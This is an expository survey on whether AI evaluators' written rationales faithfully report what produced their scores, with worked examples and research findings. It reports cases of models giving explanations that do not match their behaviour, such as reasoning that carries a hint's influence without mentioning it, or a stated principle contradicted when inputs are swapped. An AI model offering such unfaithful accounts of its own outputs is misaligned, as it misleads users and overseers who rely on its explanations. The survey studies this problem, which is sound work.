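# Faithfulness of the written explanations that AI evaluators give with their scores

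## Evaluators that give a score and a written explanation

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score an item, such as an answer to a question, a translation, a picture or a video, or to pick the better of two items. Developers use these models when there are too many items for people to rate. Many newer evaluators also write an explanation of the score, called a rationale, which can be anything from a phrase to several paragraphs. A rationale is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the score, and it can be fluent and look sensible without being faithful.

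In a hypothetical case, an image-quality model gives a photograph of a street at night 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, with the rationale "heavy noise in the shadows". The photographer can't tell from this output whether the noise is there and lowered the score, or whether the model scores dark pictures low in general and mentions noise because such remarks tend to accompany dark pictures and low scores.

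### Where the scores go

The best-known use of a learned evaluator is to train another model. A language model writes answers, the evaluator (called a reward model in this role) scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, also describes using evaluators without changing the language model's parameters. A system can generate several candidate answers and keep the one with the highest score, or use the evaluation to revise an answer after writing it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that evaluators can filter machine-written training data. Researchers also use evaluator scores to rank chatbots on benchmarks. For images, *VisualQuality-R1* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an evaluator to measure progress in image generation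 and in super-resolution, which reconstructs a sharp picture from a coarse one. Similar evaluators exist for generated video.

Most of these uses need only the score. A training algorithm works equally well whether the explanation is true, false or missing, so an error in the explanation can go unnoticed for a long time.

### Scalar reward models

The older design, the scalar reward model, outputs a score without a written explanation. It starts out as a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, the hidden state, at each position. A final layer normally turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number. In the usual version, as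 *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, a linear layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and answer.

The training data are usually pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the one that a human rater preferred. Training then follows the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability of preference. For a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, with r for the score,

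P(a⁺ preferred to a⁻) = σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for the pair is −log P, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the difference is 0.8, the model's probability for the human choice is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would fall to 0.31 and the loss would rise to 1.17. Adding ten to both scores would not change the loss. As Liu and colleagues point out, this objective constrains only differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself.

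Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* that scalar reward models, which output only a score, give no reasons and easily learn accidental patterns in the data. If raters happened to prefer the longer answer in most pairs, the model will learn to favour length, and users can't tell this from the score alone.

### Evaluators that write

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to evaluate an item, often with no special training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement for open-ended questions. For each criterion in a rubric, the judge receives the question, an answer and that criterion, and outputs True or False. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer satisfies, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

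A generative reward model gives its score or verdict in the text it writes, and its developers have usually trained it for this purpose. Con-J, built by Ye and colleagues, compares two answers and outputs a short structured record with a step-by-step assessment in a "rationale" field, followed by its choice in a "better_answer" field. Mixed designs, which Wu calls semi-scalar, use one output layer to write a critique and another to produce a number. In a variant that Liu and colleagues describe, the model first reasons in text about whether an answer is correct, and the score is the probability it then assigns to the word "Yes".

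### Three output orders

An evaluator can give the score only, the score and then a rationale, or a rationale and then the score. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, called the two orders with a rationale "rate-explain" and "analyze-rate". The order fixes what can influence what:

| Order | Possible influences on the score | Possible influences on the rationale |
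|---|---|---|
| Score only | prompt, item | no rationale |
| Score, then rationale | prompt, item | prompt, item, score |
| Rationale, then score | prompt, item, rationale | prompt, item |

The middle row follows from how language models generate text. They produce one token at a time, and each token depends only on those before it. Chiang and Lee point out that the score would therefore be the same if the model stopped right after giving it. A rationale written after the score cannot have affected it. The rationale may still be correct, since the model's internal state at the moment of scoring could already contain the reasons it later writes down.

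Asking for a rationale can affect the score even if the rationale comes after it, because the request is in the prompt, before the score. Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's scores changed, and matched human ratings better, when the prompt asked it to explain each score after giving it. They guess that a model that has to explain its score tends to give scores that are easy to explain.

A rationale written before the score can influence it, and some evidence suggests that it does. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked four GPT models to rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times for each version of the prompt. With one version of GPT-4, the mean score was 5.34 when the prompt asked for reasons first and 3.26 when it asked for the score first, although the reasons were similar. They conjecture that the reasons, once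 written, raised the score. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it, because the two prompts also differ in wording. With a later version of GPT-4, the means were nearly equal, at 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first.

This kind of influence does not always help. Zhang and colleagues found that judges that gave the verdict before the critique were generally better for training other models, especially when the judge was weak. They suggest this may be because a weak judge writes an inaccurate critique and then bases its verdict on it.

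### Why a rationale that comes first may still be idle

Write x for the item together with the prompt, c for the rationale and s for the score. For an evaluator that writes the rationale first,

p(c, s | x) = p(c | x) · p(s | x, c).

The probability that the evaluator outputs a particular rationale c and score s for an item x is the probability that it writes c for x, times the probability that it gives s when both x and c are in its input. Ye and colleagues use the same decomposition. Summing over all the rationales the evaluator might write gives the probability of the score alone, p(s | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(s | x, c).

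The last factor, p(s | x, c), conditions on the item x as well as the rationale c, so the evaluator can produce a score without using the rationale. At one extreme, p(s | x, c) = p(s | x), and the score would be the same after any rationale. At the other, p(s | x, c) = p(s | c), and the item affects the score only through what the rationale says about it. Real evaluators may fall anywhere between. The factorisation holds for all of them because it is an identity of probability theory, so writing the rationale first shows only that it could have influenced the score.

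Agreement between the rationale and the score is also weak evidence that the rationale is faithful. Visible noise in the street photograph could lead the model to write "heavy noise in the shadows" and, through a separate process, to output 2.1. Such comments and scores would then occur together across thousands of pictures even if the comments never affected the scores. To test for an effect, someone has to change the sentence, keep the photograph the same, and see whether the score changes.

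### Reasoning traces and justifications

Reasoning models, the language models that write out long working before they answer, may produce two texts to consider. The first is the working, called the reasoning trace, and the second is a shorter justification given with the score in the answer. An LLM judge built on such a model might write a page of trace, then a score, then two sentences of justification. The trace could have caused the score, but the justification could not because it came afterward. The justification can also leave out something that the trace discussed at length. A test result for one of the two texts therefore does not carry over to the other.

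The recent image-quality models use a simpler format, in which the thinking trace is the only written explanation of the score. VisualQuality-R1 is prompted to write its thinking process between one pair of markers and only a single score between another. *Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same format, and *Reasoning as Representation* (2025), a later analysis of that model, treats the text between the thinking markers as the model's reasoning about quality.

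### Human scores and two correlations

Image-quality models learn from the mean opinion score (MOS), the average rating that human viewers gave a picture or video. For *KonIQ-10k* (2019), a dataset of 10,073 photographs, crowd workers rated pictures as bad (1), poor (2), fair (3), good (4) or excellent (5), and the researchers used test questions with known answers to filter out unreliable workers. *A survey on IQA* (2021), on image quality assessment, reports that the dataset has 1.2 million ratings from 1,467 workers, or roughly 120 per picture. A MOS does not record why viewers chose their ratings, and two viewers who both chose "poor" may have disliked different things.

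Researchers measure how well a model's scores match the MOS with two correlations, both of which run from −1 to 1. The linear correlation (PLCC, for Pearson) measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. It is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The rank correlation (SRCC, for Spearman) depends only on order. For n pictures without ties, SRCC = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a picture's two ranks. For example, if four pictures have MOS values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a model gives them 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0, SRCC is 1 because the order is the same, but PLCC is 0.81 because the spacing is different. On KonIQ's test pictures, Q-Insight reached a PLCC of 0.933 and an SRCC of 0.916, but these figures are calculated from its scores alone and don't measure its rationales.

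### Training on the score alone

In outcome-only training, a model learns to write rationales and scores together without anyone grading the rationales. Q-Insight uses this method. For each training picture, the model generates eight outputs, each with a rationale and a score. An output earns a reward of 1 if its score is within 0.35 of the picture's mean opinion score (MOS), and 0 otherwise. A separate reward depends on the format, such as whether the rationale sits between its markers. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive result more probable and the others less probable.

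Suppose viewers gave the street photograph a MOS of 2.3, and the eight scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.4, 2.5, 1.7, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.4. If all eight outputs are in the right format, the format reward cancels out. Only the first four scores fall inside the margin, so the mean and standard deviation of the score reward are both 0.5. The first four outputs therefore receive +1 and the other four −1. That value applies to every token of the output, including the trace. A trace that ends in 2.1 receives the same reinforcement whether it describes heavy noise in the shadows or a blurred sky.

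*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines an outcome-level reward as one given only at the end of the whole output, with zero reward at every earlier step. The score reward in Q-Insight is narrower than this definition requires, because it depends only on the number in the output. Li and colleagues also trained the model to name the type and severity of a distortion, such as noise or blur, because training on scores alone left it poor at perceiving distortions. The reward for this second task also depends only on the final answer, not on the trace.

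Wu and colleagues replace the fixed margin with a reward for correct ranking. VisualQuality-R1 generates six outputs per picture. From each output's score, the algorithm computes the probability p that the picture is better than another in the batch, accounting for how much both pictures' scores vary. If viewers gave the picture the higher MOS, the reward for that comparison is √p (for example, 0.9 when p is 0.81). The final reward is the average over all the other pictures. This reward is more fine-grained than a yes or no, but it still depends only on scores.

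Con-J's training has a similar gap. Ye and colleagues sampled eight judgments per question, sorted them by whether the verdict matched the human label, and trained the model to favour the ones that matched. They produced more examples by telling the model which answer was better and having it write a judgment to fit, so some of the rationales it learned from were written after the verdict was fixed.

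The rationales may still be accurate despite this. If the score depends on the text, rationales that name actual defects will tend to lead to more accurate scores, and training will favour them. If the score depends only on the picture, accurate and irrelevant rationales earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour accurate ones. Knowing the training recipe isn't enough to tell which case applies to a given model, because that depends on p(s | x, c).

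### What people hope to get from a rationale

The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) expects explanations to help users understand and trust an evaluation and to make it more accurate. It treats feedback, which gives concrete suggestions for improving the evaluated item, as a separate kind of output. Ye and colleagues want rationales to involve people in the evaluation and make a model less prone to the biases of its training data. Wu and colleagues propose using quality descriptions to give image-processing algorithms targeted corrections.

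These hopes depend on different properties of the text. Writing a rationale might improve the score even if no one reads it. For the rationale to help someone correct a picture, the defect it describes must be there. A photographer who reads "heavy noise in the shadows" and cleans up the shadows gains something if they were noisy, whatever the model's score was based on. For the rationale to help diagnose the score, the defect must also have affected the score. If the model gave the 2.1 because the photograph was dark, the cleaned version will get much the same score, and the photographer will not know why.

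## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a score

Researchers who test model explanations usually start by defining a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. For a learned evaluator, the prediction is the score. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopted this definition from earlier work. The definition leaves unclear what a model's reasoning process is. Jacovi and Goldberg raise this question and observe that, in practice, researchers had defined faithfulness by whichever test they used.

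### The photograph and the evaluator

When an evaluator gives a photograph a low score of 2.1 and writes "heavy noise in the shadows", readers will understand that the photograph has noise in its shadows and that the noise lowered the score. The words state only the first claim, and readers infer the second because the score is low. The evaluator could state the second claim explicitly by writing "I marked it down for noise", but that would not make it more likely to be true.

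The claim about the photograph can be true even when the claim about the evaluator is false. For instance, the shadows may be noisy, but the evaluator would have given a clean dark picture the same score. A photographer who zooms in and finds the noise may think this confirms the whole explanation, but it confirms only the claim about the photograph.

An explanation can also be wrong about the photograph but faithful to the score. If the evaluator mistakes the glitter on wet asphalt for noise, an explanation that blames noise misdescribes the photograph but correctly reports why the score is low. Such an explanation would help a developer see what went wrong. Faithfulness applies to wrong scores as much as to right ones, so Jacovi and Goldberg reject any test of it that relies on correct answers supplied by people.

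Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, make the same distinction for language models in general, separating hallucination research, which checks explanations against the world, from faithfulness research, which checks them against the model. Anyone with the picture can look for noise, but finding out whether noise lowered the score takes an experiment on the evaluator, not a closer reading of the rationale. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanation would not need one.

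*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to assess rather than as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. This works for claims about the item, since the photographer can accept or reject "there is noise in the shadows" on its merits. It doesn't help someone who wants a higher score and needs to know what to change. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

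### Properties that readers mistake for faithfulness

An explanation is grounded if what it says about the item is true. Grounding is easy to confuse with faithfulness, and several other properties are just as easy to confuse with it. In every row of this table, the evaluator gave the photograph 2.1 mainly because it is dark. The noise in the picture had no effect on the score, but the rationale attributes the score to noise.

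| Property | When a rationale has it | How an unfaithful rationale can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Readers find it convincing | Night photographs are often noisy, so the photographer believes it |
| Agreement with human reasons | It names the reasons that human raters gave | The raters also complained about noise |
| Disclosure | It mentions a factor known to have changed the score | It mentions a "cheap phone" caption that took 0.1 off the score, then blames noise for the rest |
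| Dependence | Changing it, with the picture fixed, changes the score | "Clean shadows" would raise the score, but the evaluator wrote "heavy noise" because the picture is dark |
| Sufficiency | The score is predictable from it alone | Dark pictures get both this phrase and a score near 2 |
| Grounding | What it says about the picture is true | The noise is there |

Jacovi and Goldberg give plausibility the most attention. Their example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns what people find convincing, but nothing in its training ties its text to the model's decision. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake it for the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A faithful explanation can also be implausible. In the table's example, "the picture is mostly dark"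 would be faithful, but a photographer who set out to capture a night scene might find it ridiculous.

An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights would not reflect how the model made its predictions.

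Plausibility and agreement with human reasons are harder to separate, and Herrewijnen and colleagues define plausibility in a way that covers both. The two can differ, however. An expert may find the rationale "colour fringes around the street lamps" convincing even though no rater mentioned fringes. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that experts and lay readers can judge the same explanation differently, and that comparing an explanation with a single human one penalises other valid explanations. Mean opinion scores usually come with no human explanation for comparison.

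Disclosing what influenced a score is only part of explaining it faithfully. Suppose that noise lowered the score from 3.5 to 2.3 and the "cheap phone" caption lowered it further to 2.1. The rationale "Heavy noise in the shadows" correctly identifies the larger influence, though it omits the caption. If the rationale instead reads "the caption mentions a cheap phone, which I ignored", it discloses the caption but falsely denies its effect. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that tests which plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) describes a test that covers more than one planted factor by checking whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that most affect its answers.

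An explanation can also show sufficiency without dependence, or the reverse. If the evaluator outputs 2.1 and then writes "a poor 2.1, with heavy noise", anyone can read the score off the explanation, but the explanation had no influence on the score. For the reverse case, suppose that changing "heavy" to "slight" would raise the score by 0.2, but the phrase "heavy noise" accompanies scores anywhere from 1.5 to 3. The score then depends on the phrase, but readers can't predict the score accurately from the phrase alone.

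*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a sufficiency test for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, a model judged that people talking outside a building might or might not be having a chat before work, and explained that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. The researchers turned this explanation into a new pair of sentences, "People are talking" and "They are having a chat". The model now judged that the second sentence did follow from the first, so the reason it had given was not enough to produce its original answer.

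### Explaining a number

A model that sorts reviews into positive and negative has only one alternative to each answer, but a score has many. A rationale can therefore explain why a score is low without explaining why it is 2.1 and not 2.6. If the score rates a picture's quality, "heavy noise in the shadows" would fit either number, as would most comments a person might make about the picture.

Atanasova and colleagues cite a finding from cognitive science that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An explanation that answers this is contrastive, and a contrastive explanation of a score has to name the alternative score. Noise might be the reason the photograph got 2.1 instead of 4, while a slight tilt of the horizon might be the reason it got 2.1 instead of 2.6. Both explanations can be faithful because they answer different questions.

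Madsen and colleagues tested contrastive explanations of yes-or-no decisions. In their example, a language model rejects a job candidate, and the user asks for a minimal edit to the résumé that would change the answer. The model replaces a biology degree with one in computer science. The researchers then submit the edited résumé in a new session, so that the earlier conversation can't influence the result, and the explanation passes if the answer is now yes. The same procedure would work for scores. If an evaluator wrote that removing the noise would raise a photograph's score to 2.6, someone could remove the noise and have the picture scored again. A result of 2.2 would count against the explanation. If the evaluator wrote only "heavy noise in the shadows," no particular new score could contradict it, because it doesn't specify how much the noise affected the score.

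Sometimes nothing in the picture explains the exact score. If viewers gave the photograph 2.3 on average, Q-Insight's training would reward 2.1 and 2.6 equally. Reward models trained on pairs of answers learn only the differences between scores, so quality can explain only why one answer scored higher than another.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, account for a whole score by dividing a model's output among the parts of its input. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) uses this method. To find the contribution of one part, the method compares outputs with and without it across many combinations of the other parts. The contributions, added to the output for an empty input, equal the model's output exactly. For example, a breakdown of the 2.1 might start from 3.1, subtract 0.7 for darkness and subtract 0.3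 for noise. A rationale that mentions only noise would then cover 0.3 of the 1.0 drop.

### How much a short text can cover

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any readable explanation could be completely faithful, because an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. For example, there are far fewer short English phrases than possible photographs, so many photographs must share a phrase such as "heavy noise in the shadows" even though the evaluator processed them differently. The phrase will fit some of them badly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgment.

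Zaman and Srivastava similarly argue that a language model's written reasoning has to leave things out, because it turns computation spread over many parallel components into a linear narrative. This is a reasonable defence of a rationale that omits a minor influence, but not of one whose omission changes what the reader will do. For example, if darkness took 0.7 off a photo's score and noise took off 0.3, a photographer who reads only about noise will work on the wrong problem, even though everything in the rationale is true.

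Longer rationales don't solve this on their own. An evaluator could list noise, blur, darkness, tilt and the caption for every picture. It would then mention whatever had changed the score, but readers couldn't tell which item mattered. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proposes a metric that accounts for a model's ability to trade conciseness against comprehensiveness. A narrower question also helps. No phrase could convey everything that produced a score of 2.1, but "the horizon is tilted" might fully explain why the photograph scored 0.5 below an otherwise identical one.

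### The direct path and the path through the text

When the rationale comes first, the picture can influence the score directly and also through the text. A simple model has one term for each path:

s = a · q(x) + b · r(c)

Here q(x) is the quality that the evaluator reads from the image x, r(c) is the quality described in the rationale c, and a and b are weights. Let a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and let both q and r be 2.1 for the street photograph. The score is 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 2.1 = 2.1. If we keep the photograph but replace the rationale with one that describes quality two points higher, the score becomes 0.9 × 2.1 + 0.1 × 4.1 = 2.3, an increase of 0.2. Replacing the photograph with one two points better, while keeping the original rationale, raises the score by 1.8.

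Zaman and Srivastava measure the same two quantities in language models, using a method called causal mediation analysis. Let x′ be a changed input and c′ the text that the model writes for it. Then, averaged over inputs,

direct effect = s(x′, c) − s(x, c)

indirect effect = s(x, c′) − s(x, c).

In the example, these effects are 1.8 and 0.2, which add up to the total change of 2.0 because the formula is linear. If the evaluator gave more weight to the text for some pictures than for others, the two effects might not add up to the total.

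The evaluator's ordinary rationales and scores would not reveal the weights a and b. If the rationale always describes the quality that the evaluator reads from the image, then r(c) = q(x), and the score equals q(x) for any a and b that sum to 1. An evaluator with b = 0.1 would therefore give every picture the same rationale and score as one with b = 1. Their scores would differ only on a mismatched pair, such as the old photograph with a new rationale.

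Now let a = 0 and b = 1, so that the score depends entirely on the text. Suppose this evaluator writes "heavy noise in the shadows" for any picture below a certain brightness, and the phrase yields a score of 2.1. Replacing it with a rationale that yields 4.1 raises the score by the full two points, the most dependence a test could find. But the phrase itself depends on brightness, which the explanation doesn't mention, so if the photographer removes the noise and leaves the brightness alone, the evaluator will write the same phrase and give the same 2.1.

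Some evidence suggests that this happens in language models. Zaman and Srivastava gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. They found that the hint affected the answer indirectly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned it. They take this as evidence that the reasoning influenced the answer. It also suggests that reasoning can pass on an influence without naming it. However, their automatic check for mentions had a recall of only 31%, so some of the reasoning classed as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that accumulates through the reasoning, mostly without showing in the text, so that no single sentence would look wrong.

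### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the common tests of faithfulness instead measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together. They accept Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful explanation has to match the process inside the model. The common tests compare the model's outputs before and after an edit to the input or the explanation, without examining that process.

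The argument rests on three further premises. Nobody can observe a model's real reasons and compare them with the stated ones, so there is no ground truth. A model may also produce its answers and its explanations through different internal pathways, perhaps with no shared parameters, and the two could still agree. Passing a test is provisional, because the next edit might expose a contradiction. Self-consistency is therefore necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Parcalabescu and Frank compare the existing tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a false story consistent for hours.

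They also ran eight existing tests and their own measure on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For one model, LLaMA 2-7b, and one task, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65% depending on the test. Some of this spread is expected, because the 65% came from explanations written after the answer and the 1% from reasoning written before it. But the range was still 1% to 58% among the tests of reasoning alone. The tests therefore can't all be measuring the same thing, though some may still measure faithfulness.

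Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to compare how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation. They say this gets closer to the model's inner workings but is still a measure of self-consistency. In the street photograph, for example, the shadows could contribute heavily to both the score and the rationale for different reasons, affecting the score because they are dark and the rationale because they are noisy.

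Madsen and colleagues defend consistency checks for explanations that make a testable claim about behaviour. If the model claims that a different degree would have changed its answer, and changing the degree does change the answer, then the claim was true. They add that a model might pass without any knowledge of itself, by imitating people well enough both when it decides and when it explains. They would still call its explanation faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank would not, because the process that produces the answer and the process that produces the explanation might have nothing in common. The two groups disagree about whether faithfulness concerns what a model does or how it does it. A true claim about behaviour is enough for a photographer who wants to know which edit will raise the score, but a developer who worries about untested conditions needs to know about the mechanism.

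Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also define faithfulness by behaviour: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In their experiments, a second model predicts the first one's answer to a similar question, once without seeing the explanation of the original answer and once with it. If A₀ and A₁ are the accuracies without and with the explanation,

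normalized simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% would have a gain of 30%, because it would remove 30% of the errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Explanations borrowed from other models that had given the same answer helped nearly as much. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with borrowed ones. Most of the benefit therefore required no special access to the model's reasons, and only the remaining few points are evidence of such access. Although explanations helped on average, between 5% and 15% of them misled all five predictor models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle of not taking active measures,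 but when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Other researchers take up the premise about ground truth. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses models that researchers have edited so that the faithful explanation is known in advance, and counts how often a metric scores that explanation above the alternatives. *NeuroFaith* (2025) compares explanations with an analysis of the model's internals, the kind of evidence that Parcalabescu and Frank call for. They warn that even with this evidence, nobody has settled how much the processes behind an answer and an explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

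### What a test result can establish

Tests can show unfaithfulness more easily than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg explain that one counterexample can disprove a general claim of faithfulness, while proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. Suppose an evaluator attributes a score of 2.1 to noise. If removing only the noise leaves the score at 2.1, that is strong evidence against the rationale. If the score rises to 2.6, the noise mattered, but something else may have mattered more.

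Counterexamples also need careful interpretation. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many tests depend on assumptions that fail for language models. One is that similar inputs get similar answers only if the reasoning is similar, yet deleting a comma can change a model's answer. Another is that the parts of an input contribute independently. Models also give different answers to the same input on different runs, so a change in score from 2.1 to 2.3 means little if repeated runs vary by 0.3. Editing a photograph can change more than intended. Software that removes noise often blurs fine detail, and the score might change because of the blur.

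A failed test counts against the explanation the model gave, but not necessarily against the model's ability to give faithful explanations. Madsen and colleagues consider failures less informative than passes, which seems to contradict Jacovi and Goldberg, but they are asking about that ability, and a different prompt might have produced a faithful explanation. Atanasova and colleagues also warn against treating their test's failure rate as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, because the test covers only one kind of influence and depends on how well a helper model finds words that change the prediction.

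*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) proposes that, once the evidence is fixed, an LLM judge's explanation should not change the probability of any verdict. Formally, p(s | x, c) = p(s | x), where x is the evidence, c the explanation and s the verdict. The same equation describes a rationale that has no effect on the score, so a random remark about the weather would satisfy it. A judge that wrote varying rationales for the same evidence and scored strictly by them would violate the condition, even if each rationale gave the exact basis of its score.

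Tapwal and colleagues consider the condition too hard to verify directly, so they test cue invariance instead, which requires the verdict and the explanation to stay stable when a label changes but the text does not. Cue invariance is a reasonable requirement for a judge, but it is different from faithfulness. An evaluator could pass the test even if it marks down pictures for being dark and attributes the low scores to noise. An evaluator that lowered a score because of a label would fail, even if its explanation admitted this.

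A positive result is easier to defend when the claim is narrow. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest grading faithfulness separately for each model and task, or for groups of similar inputs. A developer could take 200 night photographs whose rationales list noise as a fault and 200 equally noisy ones whose rationales list only other faults. The developer would score each photograph several times, remove the noise without changing the brightness, and score it several times again. If scores rose by 0.5 on average in the first group and by 0.1 in the second, a mention of noise would carry information about how this evaluator scores night photographs. The experiment would not show whether the same is true for daylight photographs.

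## Whether writing an explanation makes the score more accurate

Developers often have an evaluator write its rationale before its score because they expect this to make the score more accurate. The argument is that judging an item takes intermediate checks, and writing the rationale first gives a language model room to carry them out.

A maths question that Ye and colleagues gave to Con-J is an example of such checks. Soldiers are building a 2,000-metre line and average 350 metres a day for the first three days. The judge has to choose between two answers, 700 metres and 475 metres, for how much they must build on each of the remaining two days. To check them, it multiplies 350 by 3 to get 1,050, subtracts that from 2,000, and halves the remaining 950. A judge that writes an explanation first can put down each number and use it in the next step, while one that gives its verdict at once has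 to do all of this while processing the prompt.

### The first trained evaluators that write

Lunjun Zhang and others built evaluators on this idea in *Generative Verifiers* (2024). According to Ye and colleagues, a language model learned to imitate rationales, each paired with the word "Yes" or "No". The rationales came from another model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, or from an algorithm. The score is the probability the trained model assigns to "Yes".

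Such an evaluator may write a different rationale each time it runs, and averaging several runs makes the score depend less on any one of them. With K rationales c₁ to c_K for an item x,

score = (1/K) · Σ p("Yes" | x, c_k).

If three rationales lead to probabilities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, the average is 0.58, which favours "Yes". A majority vote would give "No", because two of the three probabilities are below 0.5. The average takes into account how confident each run was.

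Con-J's training instead favours judgments with the right verdict, j⁺, over other judgments on the same question, j⁻. The loss, from a method called direct preference optimization, is

−log σ( η · log[π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺)] − η · log[π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻)] ).

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and η is a constant. The loss falls as the right judgment becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. A version that only imitated correct judgments reached 64.2% accuracy on maths, compared with 63.4% for the untrained model and 85.0% for the full method.

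A scalar reward model trained from the same base model and data as Con-J scored 84.8% on maths. On code, it scored 69.4% and Con-J scored 70.1%. Neither the maths nor the code difference was statistically significant. Con-J was significantly better only in creative writing, at 72.4% against 69.4%. This fits poorly with the argument for writing explanations, under which the gains should be largest where there are the most steps to check.

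The two models differ in more than the text, because the scalar model has a new output layer trained from scratch. A cleaner comparison is between the full Con-J and a version trained and tested without rationales. That version did about as well as the full one on ordinary maths questions. Ye and colleagues suggest that the answers already contained their own working, so the judge had little to gain from writing more.

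Rationales did help when the training data were misleading. Ye and colleagues rewrote some training pairs so that the better answer was in a more conversational style, then tested the models on pairs with the styles reversed. The version without rationales did significantly worse once more than 20% of the training pairs had this bias. With a bias towards longer answers, the threshold was 33%. In these tests, writing rationales seems to have kept the judge from learning a shortcut, which is a different benefit from giving it room to make intermediate checks.

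### Whether a single pass is enough

The theoretical case for the first two steps comes from work on value models, which estimate how likely a language model is to finish a maths problem correctly, given a partial solution. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that outputs this estimate directly has a fixed number of layers, however hard the problem is. Under standard assumptions, such a model can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Some value functions are as hard as anything in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which most theorists believe is larger than TC⁰. Writing lifts the limit because each new token allows another pass through the layers.

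In the theory, the text can grow with the size of the problem, but Shan and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning has a practical length limit. The theory also concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show how many everyday judgments need more than one pass.

Their experiments support the theory for maths. They trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size. The models that gave an estimate directly had nearly the same error at every size. The models that reasoned first had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as the models grew. When the task was to pick the best of eight possible next steps, the reasoning model was right 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for the direct model and 12.5% for guessing.

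Besides writing out their reasoning, the reasoning models received a description of the language model they were assessing, which the direct model did not. Without the description, one reasoning model's mean squared error rose from 0.051 to 0.058, still below the direct model's 0.067. GPT-5, which reasoned and had the description but no special training, had an error of 0.129, so a model that reasons can still do worse than a trained model that writes nothing.

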